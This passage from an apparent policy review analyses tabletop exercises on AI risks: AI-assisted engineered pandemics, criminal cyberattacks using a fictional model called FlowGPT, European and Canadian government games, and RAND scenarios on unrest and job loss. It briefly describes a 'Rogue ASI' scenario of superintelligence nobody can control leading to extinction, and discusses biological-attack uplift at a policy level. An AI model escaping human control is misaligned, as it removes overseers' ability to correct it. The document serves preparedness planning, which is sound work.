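Pathogen surveillance also needs a lot of improvement. According to *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, an essay from the American think tank IFP, existing detection methods identify only known pathogens. They could therefore miss a virus that AI had made sufficiently different. The essay recommends metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without anyone having to decide in advance what to look for. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) describes American genomic surveillance as a set of programmes with different coverage and standards, and with uncertain funding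 that makes it hard to keep staff. It recommends a national strategy that covers engineered threats as well as ordinary disease.

The script may also have influenced the ranking. The accident and the pandemic are fixed parts of the story, so players couldn't prevent them but could easily wish they had known sooner. A group that started a month before the accident might have put laboratory inspections first. Early warning also does little to stop the governments and groups still trying to get a weapon. To counter them, players wanted ways to monitor proliferation and more intelligence and counterintelligence.

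A country could build the system that players ranked first and still respond slowly to its warnings. *AI and the New Age of Bioweapon*, a round-up of articles by Homeland Security Newswire, includes a *Washington Post* report that the Trump administration's biodefence team had shrunk and its new safeguards were late.

### The 2024 exercise in Munich

Two pandemic exercises at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and security specialists, added AI to an established format. FP Analytics, the research division of *Foreign Policy* magazine's publisher, ran the first in February 2024. Its partners included the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, and a university health-security centre, according to Brown Pandemic Center's *Munich Security Conference* (2024).

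Twenty-four senior leaders worked in pairs. They represented governments such as those of China, India and Kenya, international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), and fictional coalitions of drug companies and AI developers.

In the scenario, a new respiratory disease appears in Asia in December 2025, reaches Europe and Africa within weeks and kills a fifth of those infected. A fictional vaccine consortium uses AI to develop a vaccine, but people on social media claim that AI is dangerous. The claims spread most easily in countries that received too few vaccines during COVID-19. By July 2026 there is a safe vaccine and the pandemic is slowing. A terrorist group then admits that it made the virus using stolen laboratory equipment and AI tools, with help from disgruntled scientists.

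Before the confession, the players focused mainly on supplies and public trust. The WHO and AI teams worked together to explain that the vaccine was safe, while the teams representing poorer countries tried to get enough doses and protective equipment. Afterwards, players talked more about weapons, laboratory security and the weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The disease had not changed, so the new priorities came from learning that people had made it deliberately.

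AI can't produce a pathogen without a physical step, so players considered it urgent to screen orders for synthetic DNA. FP Analytics argues that mandatory screening should also cover benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory. A US Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require DNA companies to screen orders. In *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, Coller supports the bill but warns that it "would have to fail only once".

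FP Analytics also recommends common safety standards for laboratories, wider access to medical supplies, steady spending on biodefence and more use of AI in vaccine development. CEPI, which supported the report, leads a campaign to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a threat, so it had an interest in the vaccine recommendation. FP Analytics says it kept control of the findings.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2025 exercise

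The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, held its own exercise at the conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the fifth in a joint series with the conference. Open Philanthropy, which also helped pay for some of RAND's AGI exercises, funded the exercise.

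The 14 players came from AI, biotechnology, security and public health. They included CEPI chair Jane Halton, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, and two people from Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA.

The scenario begins in July 2026 with an unusual outbreak in several cities of a fictional country, Ankovia. Scientists see signs of genetic engineering. Over the next four weeks, reported cases rise from 54,712 to 363,333, doubling about every ten days. Investigators then trace the virus to KILL-9, an extremist group that had posed as a biotechnology start-up and used biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data. By August 2027, when a vaccine becomes available, 60 million people have died. The designers chose how contagious and deadly the virus was, so the death toll is not a forecast.

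In the last part of the exercise, players joined a fictional commission of inquiry and assessed six ways to prevent the misuse of design tools:

| Option | Players' assessment |
|---|---|
| Managed access: checking users before they can use powerful tools | Most promising, with moderate to high effectiveness and little cost to science |
| Incentives, such as making biosecurity a condition of research grants | Useful, especially within one country |
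| Built-in screening of what a tool produces | Medium to high effectiveness, but the technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but unlikely to stop a determined attacker |
| Punishments | Players disagreed sharply, and some thought they would work only nationally |
| Controls on training data | Least support, because so much biological data is already public |

Managed access, the players' favourite option, depends on checking a user's employer, qualifications and project. It might not have stopped KILL-9, which had trained virologists and an apparently legitimate company and so could have passed a superficial check. A stricter check might have caught the group, but it would have burdened small companies and researchers in poorer countries, whom the players wanted to protect.

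The players' low rating of data controls is weak evidence against the proposal. They objected mainly that existing data is already public, but the controls, as Severance and colleagues define them, would cover only future data and data that isn't already public. The players hardly discussed either kind.

They also wanted model developers to lead in setting standards, and several cited the DNA industry's voluntary screening as a good example. Two of the 14 worked in that industry, which has reason to prefer its own rules to a government's. But developers know their models better than regulators do, so a government could let them write the technical standards and then require everyone to follow them.

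Severance and colleagues drew four recommendations from the discussion:

- **Research:** governments, companies and philanthropists should pay for research into safeguards for biological AI tools.
- **National institutes:** governments should set up AI safety and security institutes whose work includes biology.
- **International cooperation:** countries should develop and share good practice through a global platform.
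- **Defensive use:** scientists and security agencies should use AI to detect outbreaks, develop medicines and find people who are planning attacks.

They state that these views are their own and not necessarily the players'. Their example of a platform is a forum that NTI itself set up.

Players said that the Biological Weapons Convention lacked the technical expertise to keep up with AI. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of scientific academies, had already tried out one possible remedy, a scientific advisory body for the convention, at a meeting in Trieste. Participants acted as the body and used AI as their trial topic. They did not try to agree on recommendations, so the exercise mainly tested whether such a body could hold a useful discussion.

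### What AI changed in the exercises

Some earlier exercises featured engineered pandemics without AI, which allows a comparison with AI-assisted scenarios. In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X*, held in Washington in May 2018, prominent people played ten US government leaders at a series of National Security Council meetings. An attacker had engineered the pathogen, according to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise*, which describes a later session with members of Congress. *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, by Cameron, Yassif and colleagues, describes NTI's 2020 Munich exercise, which also involved an apparently engineered pathogen. In February 2022, NTI brought together 22 leaders for an exercise on another fictional pandemic.

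In both Munich exercises with AI, the terrorists had trained scientists. NTI's players recalled that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda had tried to develop biological weapons, and that such groups failed mainly because they lacked expertise or the authorities caught them. AI might help a group overcome a lack of expertise, but KILL-9 already had experts. The exercise therefore can't show whether AI would let less skilled people attack, although players expected that AI soon could.

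Viral Uplift goes further by having several states and groups seek the same means at once. One of NTI's players argued that AI would help terrorists more with attack and governments more with defence, because governments generally already have the expertise to attack. If so, officials should worry most about the groups in Viral Uplift's race that lack state laboratories.

Neither Munich report estimates how much time AI saved the attackers. For the defenders, AI speeds up vaccine development in NTI's 2025 scenario, but distribution still begins about 13 months after the outbreak is discovered. In the 2024 exercise, a vaccine was ready in about seven months. Coller notes that the United States had COVID-19 vaccine doses by the end of 2020. The 2025 designers therefore gave defenders a slower vaccine than the real COVID-19 vaccine, even with AI. A different virus could be harder to vaccinate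 against, but the designers could also reasonably have assumed a faster defence.

Coller argues that AI undermines the 100-day target because officials designed the target for natural diseases, which emerge from animals in one place. An AI-designed pathogen may go unnoticed until people fall sick, and by then it could have spread widely. This is a good reason to develop vaccines faster, but much of the problem comes from the secrecy and the deliberate release. An attacker who engineered a virus without AI could also release it secretly in several cities.

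Once people were ill, AI made little difference to what they needed. Players in 2024 discussed protective equipment, vaccines and public trust, as they would have in any pandemic. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by someone who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, reaches a similar view. It argues that current AI can help moderately skilled people change existing viruses but can't invent entirely new ones, so the main defence is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses, supplemented by a few measures specific to AI.

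The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* similarly calls for investment in surveillance, medicines, attribution, DNA screening, and the evaluation and safeguarding of AI models. All of these except the work on AI models would also help against a pathogen engineered without AI. Governments can therefore reuse most of a good pandemic plan and focus their new work on who may use powerful models and whether the public will accept medicines that AI helped to design.

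### How much AI helps in practice

Whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer depends partly on how much it actually helps an attacker. According to FP Analytics, early research by OpenAI and RAND suggested that chatbots gave only limited help with planning biological attacks, much of it available elsewhere on the internet. Companies later became more worried. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that by April 2025 OpenAI thought its models were approaching a high risk. In May 2025 Anthropic published trials in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on relevant tasks by a factor of 2.53, and introduced stricter safeguards. These results show that a model can improve a plan, but carrying it out in a laboratory is harder.

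A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested laboratory work directly by giving 153 novices a sequence of tasks that stood in for some of the skills needed to produce a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. Few people in either group completed the main sequence, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. However, the group with AI tended to get further through the individual tasks. A further analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the estimate was quite uncertain.

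The trial's result is good evidence that access to a chatbot in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. If the groups were equal in size and 5% of the internet group finished the sequence, about 20% of the AI group would have had to finish for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate, which would matter if many people were trying.

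The trial also did not cover models released since mid-2025, which may give better advice or detect more of a novice's mistakes. It did not cover the specialised design tools in NTI's scenario either. Coller describes how researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used AI to design hundreds of virus genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers were experts with a well-equipped laboratory.

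The attackers in both Munich scenarios are also experts, so a trial with trained biologists would be more relevant to those scenarios than one with novices. But it would be harder to publish, because a detailed account of where AI helped most could be useful to an attacker.

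## Exercises with European and Canadian officials

Most players in the exercises described so far represented the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies. The German or Canadian government could face the same emergencies with much less influence over whoever built the AI model involved.

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, ran three exercises for senior officials in Europe, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials acted as a national cabinet, using RAND's Day After format (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

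That makes 45 to 60 players, all senior officials, whereas most players in Robot Insurgency were analysts. If these officials didn't know of a plan, their governments are more likely to have had none.

The organisers based the exercises on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including all three host countries. The officials could therefore start from a description of the risks that did not come from an AI company.

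### From FlowGPT to an open-weight rival

In turn 1, criminals use a frontier AI model called FlowGPT to carry out cyberattacks on a large scale. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

This is embarrassing for the cabinet, but it gives ministers a company to contact. If FlowGPT runs on its developer's servers, the developer can see what customers ask the model to do. The government could press the company to close criminals' accounts, check new customers' identities, block requests for attack code and give the police its records. It could also ask the company to withdraw the model temporarily, and threaten to end the company's funding if it refused.

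In turn 2, a competitor releases an open-weight model that is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards. People can run it on their own computers, so there are no accounts to close and no central record of what users ask. Criminals can remove any safeguards it has, and the developer can't recall the copies. The government presumably doesn't fund this developer, so it can't withhold funding.

The new model also makes restricting FlowGPT less useful. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks a week with FlowGPT, and stricter identity checks would stop 70 of them. If criminals then carry out 63 of those 70 with the open-weight model instead, the checks prevent only seven attacks. The checks still inconvenience honest customers as much as before, so checks that were clearly worthwhile in turn 1 may not be in turn 2.

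Shamir and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they say the second model eliminates the leverage the government had in turn 1. Officials could still ask websites to stop hosting the model, which would hinder less determined criminals, and ask cloud companies to look for customers who are using it in attacks. But these steps are slower and less reliable than closing an account.

Protecting the likely victims works about equally well in both turns, because a well-defended hospital network is harder to break into whichever model the criminals use. Players' proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on vulnerable systems. Simulating attacks is the better option because it remains useful after turn 2, and defenders could use the open-weight model to do it.

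### When cyberattacks become a national crisis

Criminals attack companies and public bodies every day, so players had to decide when the pace and scale of the attacks became a national crisis. They had no agreed triggers, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. One of the priorities that came out of the sessions was to agree on escalation thresholds in advance.

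Suppose a country averages 20 serious attacks a week, occurring independently and at random. If the threshold for ministers to meet is 30 or more attacks in a week, they will have a false alarm in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If AI suddenly doubles the average to 40, there is about a 95% chance that they will meet after the first week.

But if the average grows by 5% a week, it takes more than eight weeks to reach 30, and by then officials may have got used to the higher number. A second trigger based on growth would help detect this gradual rise, and a third based on damage would cover a single attack that cuts off a city's electricity. Real attacks often come in campaigns, so a simple count would produce more false alarms than this example suggests.

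The use of AI would be a poor trigger by itself. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which brings governments and companies together on international problems, argues in a white paper that policymakers can mostly assume attackers use AI, and that it is more important to find out how much capability AI adds and what effects it has. The Forum also thinks the biggest gap in governance is a lack of evidence on actual misuse, which exists partly because each group involved sees only part of what happens.

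The developer of FlowGPT and the model's victims would each hold part of the evidence, like the banks in CISA's second exercise. A cabinet would need both parts to judge whether the model is making attacks worse.

Players also found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the agencies couldn't decide what to protect first. The players wanted systematic reviews of cyberdefences before a crisis. This is probably their easiest request to meet, because a government can review its own hospitals and power stations without anything from an AI company.

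The European Union has started to rehearse how it would respond once a crisis has begun. On 10 and 11 June 2026, about 5,000 experts took part in Cyber Europe 2026, an exercise on attacks against railways and shipping. According to The Brussels Times' *Rail and port attacks drive EU’s first cyber defence test* (2026), it was the first EU-wide test of the 2025 Cyber Blueprint, which sets out who does what in a cyber crisis. A cabinet facing FlowGPT would still need to decide whether it was in a crisis, and a steady rise in AI-assisted crime is much harder to recognise as a crisis than a railway shutdown.

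### Acting against a company the state has paid for

The players' government backed FlowGPT and would also have to restrain it. To act against the developer, ministers would have to admit that their governance had failed and accept the political and economic harm of restricting a strategic asset. They might therefore be slower to restrict FlowGPT than an equally dangerous foreign model. The US government could face a similar conflict if it gave a developer the support that some players in Two Moonshots favoured.

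Ministers can't recover the money the state has already spent, so it isn't a good reason to leave the model running. The company's future value is a better reason, particularly if the country has no other frontier developer. But a temporary restriction wouldn't necessarily destroy the company, and if the public learned that ministers had protected it while hospitals were under attack, the political damage would probably be greater.

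The government also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks itself. It depended on voluntary assessments from the developer, which would lose money if the results were bad. Players wanted independent technical capacity to evaluate such models and a structured flow of information from developers to government.

Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement to get more of this information. The government has the most leverage before it signs the contract. A funding agreement could require the developer to report serious misuse within a day and give government testers access to the model, with payment in instalments that depend on both. In turn 1, the cabinet gave its backing first and had to ask for cooperation afterwards.

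The request for independent testing fits the interests of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the organisers, whose main job is testing models. The scenario also left the cabinet with only the developer's word to rely on. The request still seems sound, since players in Two Moonshots, which involved a very different crisis, also wanted independent verification.

Governments have begun to create such institutes, though with different degrees of access. France, Canada and the EU were founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and Germany has since set up its own, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. (CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, is a Washington think tank.)

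### Whom to warn

Players disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted countries or more broadly, including with potential adversaries. The case for sharing broadly is stronger here than in most intelligence matters, because the attackers are criminals who might attack potential adversaries too. A description of an attack helps any government protect its networks, but it also helps a hostile government learn which methods work against networks that are still unpatched.

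A cabinet could share the technical signs of an attack with most countries, and also tell close allies how investigators found them and which systems remain weak. Ministers would need to watch their own motives, since a warning about FlowGPT could drive foreign customers away from the national champion. An official who wanted to protect the company's sales could easily claim that security required secrecy.

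Players found international negotiations too slow during the crisis and wanted multilateral frameworks that could start working quickly. They also preferred specific, practical advice for the people most at risk over either silence or a broad warning. A less urgent idea was to use the attention and money that a crisis brings to make permanent improvements. That makes sense if officials have chosen the improvements beforehand, because otherwise they may fund whatever someone can propose quickly.

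The published summary combines the three sessions and reports no differences between Germany, the Netherlands and France, though some seem likely. France has Mistral, a well-known AI developer, so French officials may have had a real company in mind when they discussed acting against FlowGPT. The Netherlands has no comparable developer, so its officials might have found it easier to be strict.

Each cabinet also played alone, though the same criminals would be attacking neighbouring countries. The organisers could rerun the scenario with all three groups at once and let them telephone one another. That would show whether France would restrict its champion at Germany's request, and whether three governments with different thresholds could agree that there was a crisis.

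### RAND's 17 European games

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run a larger set of games about Europe. Its after-action report combines findings from 17 games that RAND held in Europe, or with European scenarios, between October 2025 and February 2026. If the groups were RAND's usual size, about 170 to 270 people took part. As with the American games, analysts collected the issues players considered key, and the capabilities and playbooks they thought Europe would need if AI had harmful effects.

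Grouping the 17 games by both location and subject makes them harder to interpret. Germans discussing a German crisis can show what German officials lack, but Americans playing a European scenario mostly show what Americans think Europe would do. Findings that appear in both kinds of game would be more convincing than a count across all 17.

RAND also used one of its scenarios, European Energy, in its report on loss of control. The two reports cover overlapping periods, so they probably draw on some of the same sessions. If so, their agreement about what governments need is weaker evidence than agreement between independent exercises would be.

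Designers of a European game have to decide whether players represent a single government, several governments or the EU, a problem that the American games largely avoid. In the United States, one cabinet-level committee can advise the President on energy, cyberdefence and AI together. In Europe, national governments and EU institutions share responsibility for these areas, and a power cut in one country can affect its neighbours through the connected grid. The choice of roles may affect the results as much as the crisis does, because a group playing one cabinet can recommend quick action without anyone else's consent.

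### The Canadian workshop

The Canadian exercise was a day of discussions about what the world might look like in 2030, with no simulated cabinet meeting or unfolding emergency. The Privy Council Office and CIGI hosted it in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 for about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Participants received a background paper beforehand, and remarks could not be attributed to named people afterwards.

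CIGI built the scenarios from three uncertainties:

- **Capability:** AI could stall, reach a plateau, continue to improve fast, accelerate to AGI or grow exponentially to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would vastly exceed human abilities in most cognitive work.
- **Control:** people could reliably control the most advanced systems, or they could not.
- **Number of developers:** there could be many at the frontier, two or a few, or only one.

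These make 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3). CIGI chose five, favouring extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 and easier to control | Misuse as AI spreads |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Machines gradually replace people in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that people can control | War between their owners |
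| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that people can control | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody can control | Human extinction |

CIGI considers controllable superintelligence very unlikely by 2030 but included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. The workshop therefore explored what each future would require, and the choice of futures does not indicate which is most likely.

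Participants split into groups, and CIGI reports seven discussions because two scenarios had two versions each. If each participant joined only one discussion, each group had about four people. In a group that small, one persuasive participant could easily have shaped what CIGI recorded for a scenario.

The two versions of Hyperpower differ only in who owns the superintelligence. With an American owner, participants listed grave dangers, including pre-emptive nuclear strikes by rivals and a military coup inside the United States, but they also debated whether the system could solve major global problems. With a Chinese owner, they identified no benefits, and some thought it would mean the end of the world.

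Several participants explained the difference by calling the United States an ally of Canada. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some thought the pragmatic approach was "to hope to be on their good side when they develop ASI". That may be realistic, but it leaves Canada without a plan, so an exercise in which Washington restricts Canadian access to American models would be a more useful test than another discussion of Chinese dominance.

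Participants in the Rogue ASI discussion suggested networks not connected to the internet, stockpiles, backup systems that don't need computers, and trained citizen brigades. They drew on Cold War planning for life after a nuclear attack. One participant compared these preparations to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. The comparison works well for backup systems, which would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, but less well for measures such as emergency switches for a superintelligence.

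### Recommendations and the government's response

CIGI's main recommendation is that governments prepare now for the whole range of scenarios, including AGI or ASI within five years. It argues that even a 5% chance would be too high to ignore, given what could follow. Its other proposals include:

- protections for whistleblowers who report dangerous AI systems or practices;
- national and international monitoring of AI incidents, with plans for a joint emergency response;
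- physical and digital archives that would survive an internet shutdown;
- an agreement to prevent anyone from building AGI or ASI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable.

CIGI divides its proposals into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which mainly help in one. Governments would normally implement the first group and only prepare the second, but CIGI suggests they may have to implement both as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and the drawbacks of acting are small compared with the possible harm.

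This would be difficult, because some of the bets conflict. CIGI recommends faster adoption of AI and fewer regulatory obstacles for AI Stall, but international limits on overall adoption, if necessary, for Precarious Precipice. A government can plan for both scenarios but can't fully carry out both plans at once.

There is a similar conflict over the number of developers. One participant observed that "the riskiest scenarios were ones for which ASI was in fewest hands", and the workshop particularly emphasized distributed control. But participants also worried about criminals gaining access to advanced AI, and turn 2 of the FlowGPT exercise shows how widely available models can weaken a government's control. Spreading access among accountable institutions would reduce the danger of tyranny without giving the same tools to every criminal, though someone would have to decide which institutions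 qualify.

CIGI invited participants to comment on a draft, but the final report does not necessarily represent their views. The part of CIGI that ran the workshop exists to promote international governance of AI, so its emphasis on international cooperation isn't surprising. The report, published in 2026, records no response from the Canadian government. The Privy Council Office's role as host shows official interest in the subject but doesn't commit Canada to any of the proposals.

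### What a country can do without a leading AI company

American players often assume that the most capable developers will answer when their government calls. Predd and colleagues had players who wanted to accelerate American developers' work, and RAND's societal-warfare report recommends partnerships with developers before a crisis. A country without such companies starts from a different position:

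| Aim | What US players could assume | What other countries can do |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what a model can do | Ask an American developer for access | Negotiate access, perhaps through a testing institute |
| Stop criminals using a closed model | Press its developer directly | Enforce their own market rules, or ask the developer or its government |
| Slow a rival's AI programme | Consider sabotage or export controls | Act mainly with allies, unless they control an essential supply |
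| Protect infrastructure | Strengthen networks and backups | The same |

FlowGPT was therefore an unusually favourable case for a European cabinet. RAND's study of Europe and AGI finds that Europe is behind on key measures of competitiveness and has limited leverage in the AI supply chain. In a more likely version of turn 1, the criminals would be using an American model, and a company in California would decide whether to close their accounts.

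CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* describes friction that has already arisen over access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find exploitable flaws in software by itself. Companies can cite the risk of EU regulation to justify restricting such a model, and Washington can cite national security. CEPA considers Britain to be in a different position, partly because it designed its institute to test models as well as coordinate regulation. This supports the FlowGPT players' request for technical staff. Such staff could also give a company a reason to grant access, because they might find problems it had missed.

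In the blog post *Getting frontier access*, Grimm argues that Europe's armed forces and security agencies should adopt American frontier models because relying on weaker European ones is becoming untenable. But the US government or the developer could withdraw a model in a crisis.

Suppose an American model is worth 10 units to an agency and a European one is worth 7, but an agency that loses its American model without a replacement gets only 2. If the chance of losing it is *p*, the American model is worth 10 − 8*p* on average, which is more than 7 if *p* is below 37.5%. If the agency keeps a European model ready as a backup and gets 6 after losing the American one, the American model is the better main choice up to a 75% chance of loss, before counting the cost of the backup. Grimm's argument is therefore much stronger for a government that keeps a working alternative.

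Some countries have leverage elsewhere in the supply chain, though a larger ally can still strongly influence how they use it. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the leading producer of the lithography machines that chipmakers need. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, recounts how Washington pressed the Dutch to stop exporting ASML's high-end machines to China, despite the company's opposition. It also notes that coordination between the United States and Europe on AI and national security was limited even under President Biden. European cabinets therefore should not assume that an American crisis plan includes them.

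RAND's researchers want Europe to begin with an AGI Preparedness Report, led by someone with exceptional political authority and technical credibility. They call existing strategies fragmented and Europe's awareness of frontier AI insufficient. A good report could settle what Europe should ask of American companies and what it can offer in return, though the report alone would not give any government the power to shut down a model.

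CIGI suggests that if the leading AI powers won't cooperate yet, other governments should prepare agreements that those powers could join later. A ban on superintelligence would achieve little without the United States and China. Common escalation thresholds, shared testing staff and a joint system for reporting AI misuse would be useful from the start, and France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada could set them up without American or Chinese approval.

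## RAND's exercises on unemployment, unrest and public trust

Three of RAND's AGI scenarios are about social emergencies. In Societal Warfare, China exploits Americans' anger about AI. In Economic Crisis, AI disrupts the economy. In Business and Civil Society, players act as company and civic leaders instead of officials.

RAND ran Societal Warfare seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. Its report on economic and societal impacts combines 26 runs of the other two scenarios, from April 2025 to May 2026. RAND also covers the Business and Civil Society scenario in a separate report and draws on it in its report on loss of control, so the same run may be counted in three reports.

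### Societal Warfare

The crisis begins with a coordinated Chinese information campaign that exploits Americans' existing complaints that AI takes jobs and is unsafe. It then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players act as members of the Principals Committee and have two hours, as in RAND's other cabinet exercises. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers.

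According to RAND's societal-warfare report, the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses may not be enough against such a fast-moving campaign. Sanctions can take weeks to prepare and longer to have an effect, while a video can reach millions of people in a day. These responses also don't resolve the complaint that the campaign exploits. For example, if China spreads a true story about a call centre that replaced its staff with AI, exposing China as the source doesn't restore their jobs.

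Players also struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond usefully, because protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack were hard to tell apart. Suppose a man loses his job, shares posts that Chinese agents wrote, and sets fire to a data centre. Police might arrest him the same day, but investigators could need months to find out whether China recruited him, encouraged him or had no effect on his decision. The fire would be sabotage by a foreign state if China recruited him, but if he only read some posts, it would be much closer to an ordinary crime, and retaliation against Beijing would be hard to justify.

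Blaming China too readily would also be a mistake. If officials call a protest a Chinese operation when Americans organised it themselves, the protesters will have another reason to distrust the government and will be more receptive to later foreign messages.

RAND recommends faster attribution, clearer rules on what each agency may do, and more "asymmetric" responses, which usually differ from the attack in method or area. An asymmetric response could hurt Beijing more than a counter-campaign on social media would. But Chinese leaders might not connect it with the campaign and might treat it as a new provocation, so RAND is right to ask for clear escalation strategies as well.

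Allies could help with attribution. If several countries publish the same evidence, people who distrust Washington may be more likely to believe it. The United States and its allies still lack the mechanisms to do this quickly.

### Why hostile messages work

Players concluded that hostile messages succeeded because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a message reaches a million people, 30% of whom distrust both. If it persuades 20% of the distrustful and 1% of everyone else, it persuades 67,000 people, 60,000 of whom already distrusted both.

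If social media companies remove half the posts and the message reaches half as many people, it persuades 33,500. If the message still reaches everyone but only 15% of them are distrustful, it persuades 38,500. The two measures have similar effects, but companies would have to remove posts again in each new campaign, while lower distrust would weaken every campaign. But companies can remove posts within hours and rebuilding trust may take years, so a cabinet in the middle of the crisis could realistically only turn to removing posts.

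The exercise is weak evidence that distrust works like this. The designers made China's campaign exploit existing grievances, and the people the messages were meant to persuade did not take part. The players gave their opinions on why propaganda works. Researchers could test those opinions by showing the same messages to people with different levels of trust and measuring whether their views change.

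RAND wants the government to treat public trust as a national security priority. It recommends support for retraining, community resilience, teaching people about AI, and credible safety commitments from AI companies. Retraining and safety commitments look most useful, because they address what people are complaining about. Teaching people how AI works may help them recognise a false claim, but it won't reassure someone who correctly expects to lose their job.

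Making trust a security matter is also risky, since officials might start to treat critics of AI as a threat. Some distrust is reasonable, particularly if a company has broken a promise about safety. The government would do better to try to make companies more trustworthy, for example by having outsiders check their commitments, and let public opinion follow.

### The gap between federal and state government

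State and local officials may be the first to deal with such a campaign. Players found that these officials might have to respond without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved.

Local firefighters would arrive first at the data-centre fire and would need to know which equipment is dangerous and whether a hospital depends on the building's computers. Local police might see only arson. Federal intelligence officers might know about the Chinese campaign but be unable to tell a police chief who has no security clearance. If similar fires broke out in three states, each state could treat its own as an isolated crime until somebody compared them.

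RAND recommends better coordination and a clearly designated lead for campaigns that cross state borders. Federal agencies should also prepare unclassified warnings that the lead can share with states and that a police chief can act on. A warning could describe the kind of building at risk and the signs of an attack without revealing how US intelligence agencies learned of it.

The players represented only the federal government, and RAND lists no current or former state officials among them. A governor might have described the problem differently, perhaps as federal agencies taking over an investigation and then sharing nothing. RAND could put a governor's team in a second room, give it only what a state would know, and see how long the two teams take to reach the same understanding of the attacks.

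### Jobs disappearing faster than workers can retrain

Unemployment is a background grievance in Societal Warfare, but it was one of the main problems in the 26 economic and civic games. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers much faster than retraining schemes, unemployment benefits or job programmes could respond.

Suppose AI displaces 10,000 workers a month in a region where retraining programmes can get 4,000 a month into new jobs (both figures are invented). After a year, 72,000 people are still waiting. Even if the layoffs then stopped, the programmes would need another 18 months to help them all. Expanding the programmes would shorten the wait, but only if the new jobs last. Someone who spends a year training as a bookkeeper gains little if AI can do the job by then.

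Layoffs on the scale players feared had not happened by autumn 2026, and forecasts vary widely. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model one future in which AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030 and another in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. The exercises can help governments prepare for something like the second future, but they provide no evidence about which is more likely.

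RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, so that it starts automatically when displacement passes a threshold. This would avoid months of argument in Congress while people run out of money. But officials would have trouble telling which jobs were lost to AI, because a company that replaces workers with AI may also be losing customers. A threshold based on total employment would be easier to measure, and people who lose their jobs need the money whatever the cause. The United States already has a programme that extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high enough.

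RAND also recommends pre-crisis trials of shorter working weeks, universal basic income, national service and more jobs in care. Small trials can show how people spend the money or time, but they show much less about what would happen in a whole country with too few jobs, because participants live among neighbours who still work and the money comes from outside funders. National service and care work would give people something to do as well as an income, which may matter if unemployment lasts for years.

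### Falling tax revenue and rising need

Players worried that the American tax system could fail when people needed it most. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), a RAND working paper, calculates that 84% of federal revenue comes from labour. If taxable income from labour fell by 10% and nothing else changed, federal revenue would therefore fall by about 8.4%.

A hypothetical economy of 100 workers illustrates the problem. Each worker earns $60,000 and pays a quarter of it in tax, and the government spends all the revenue. AI then replaces 20 workers. Their employers save $1.2 million in wages and pay $200,000 for the AI, so profits rise by $1 million, which the government taxes at 20%. Each unemployed person receives $20,000 in support. The example ends with half of the 20 in new jobs that pay $40,000.

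| | Before AI | 20 unemployed | 10 unemployed, 10 in new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | $1,500,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Tax on extra profits | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
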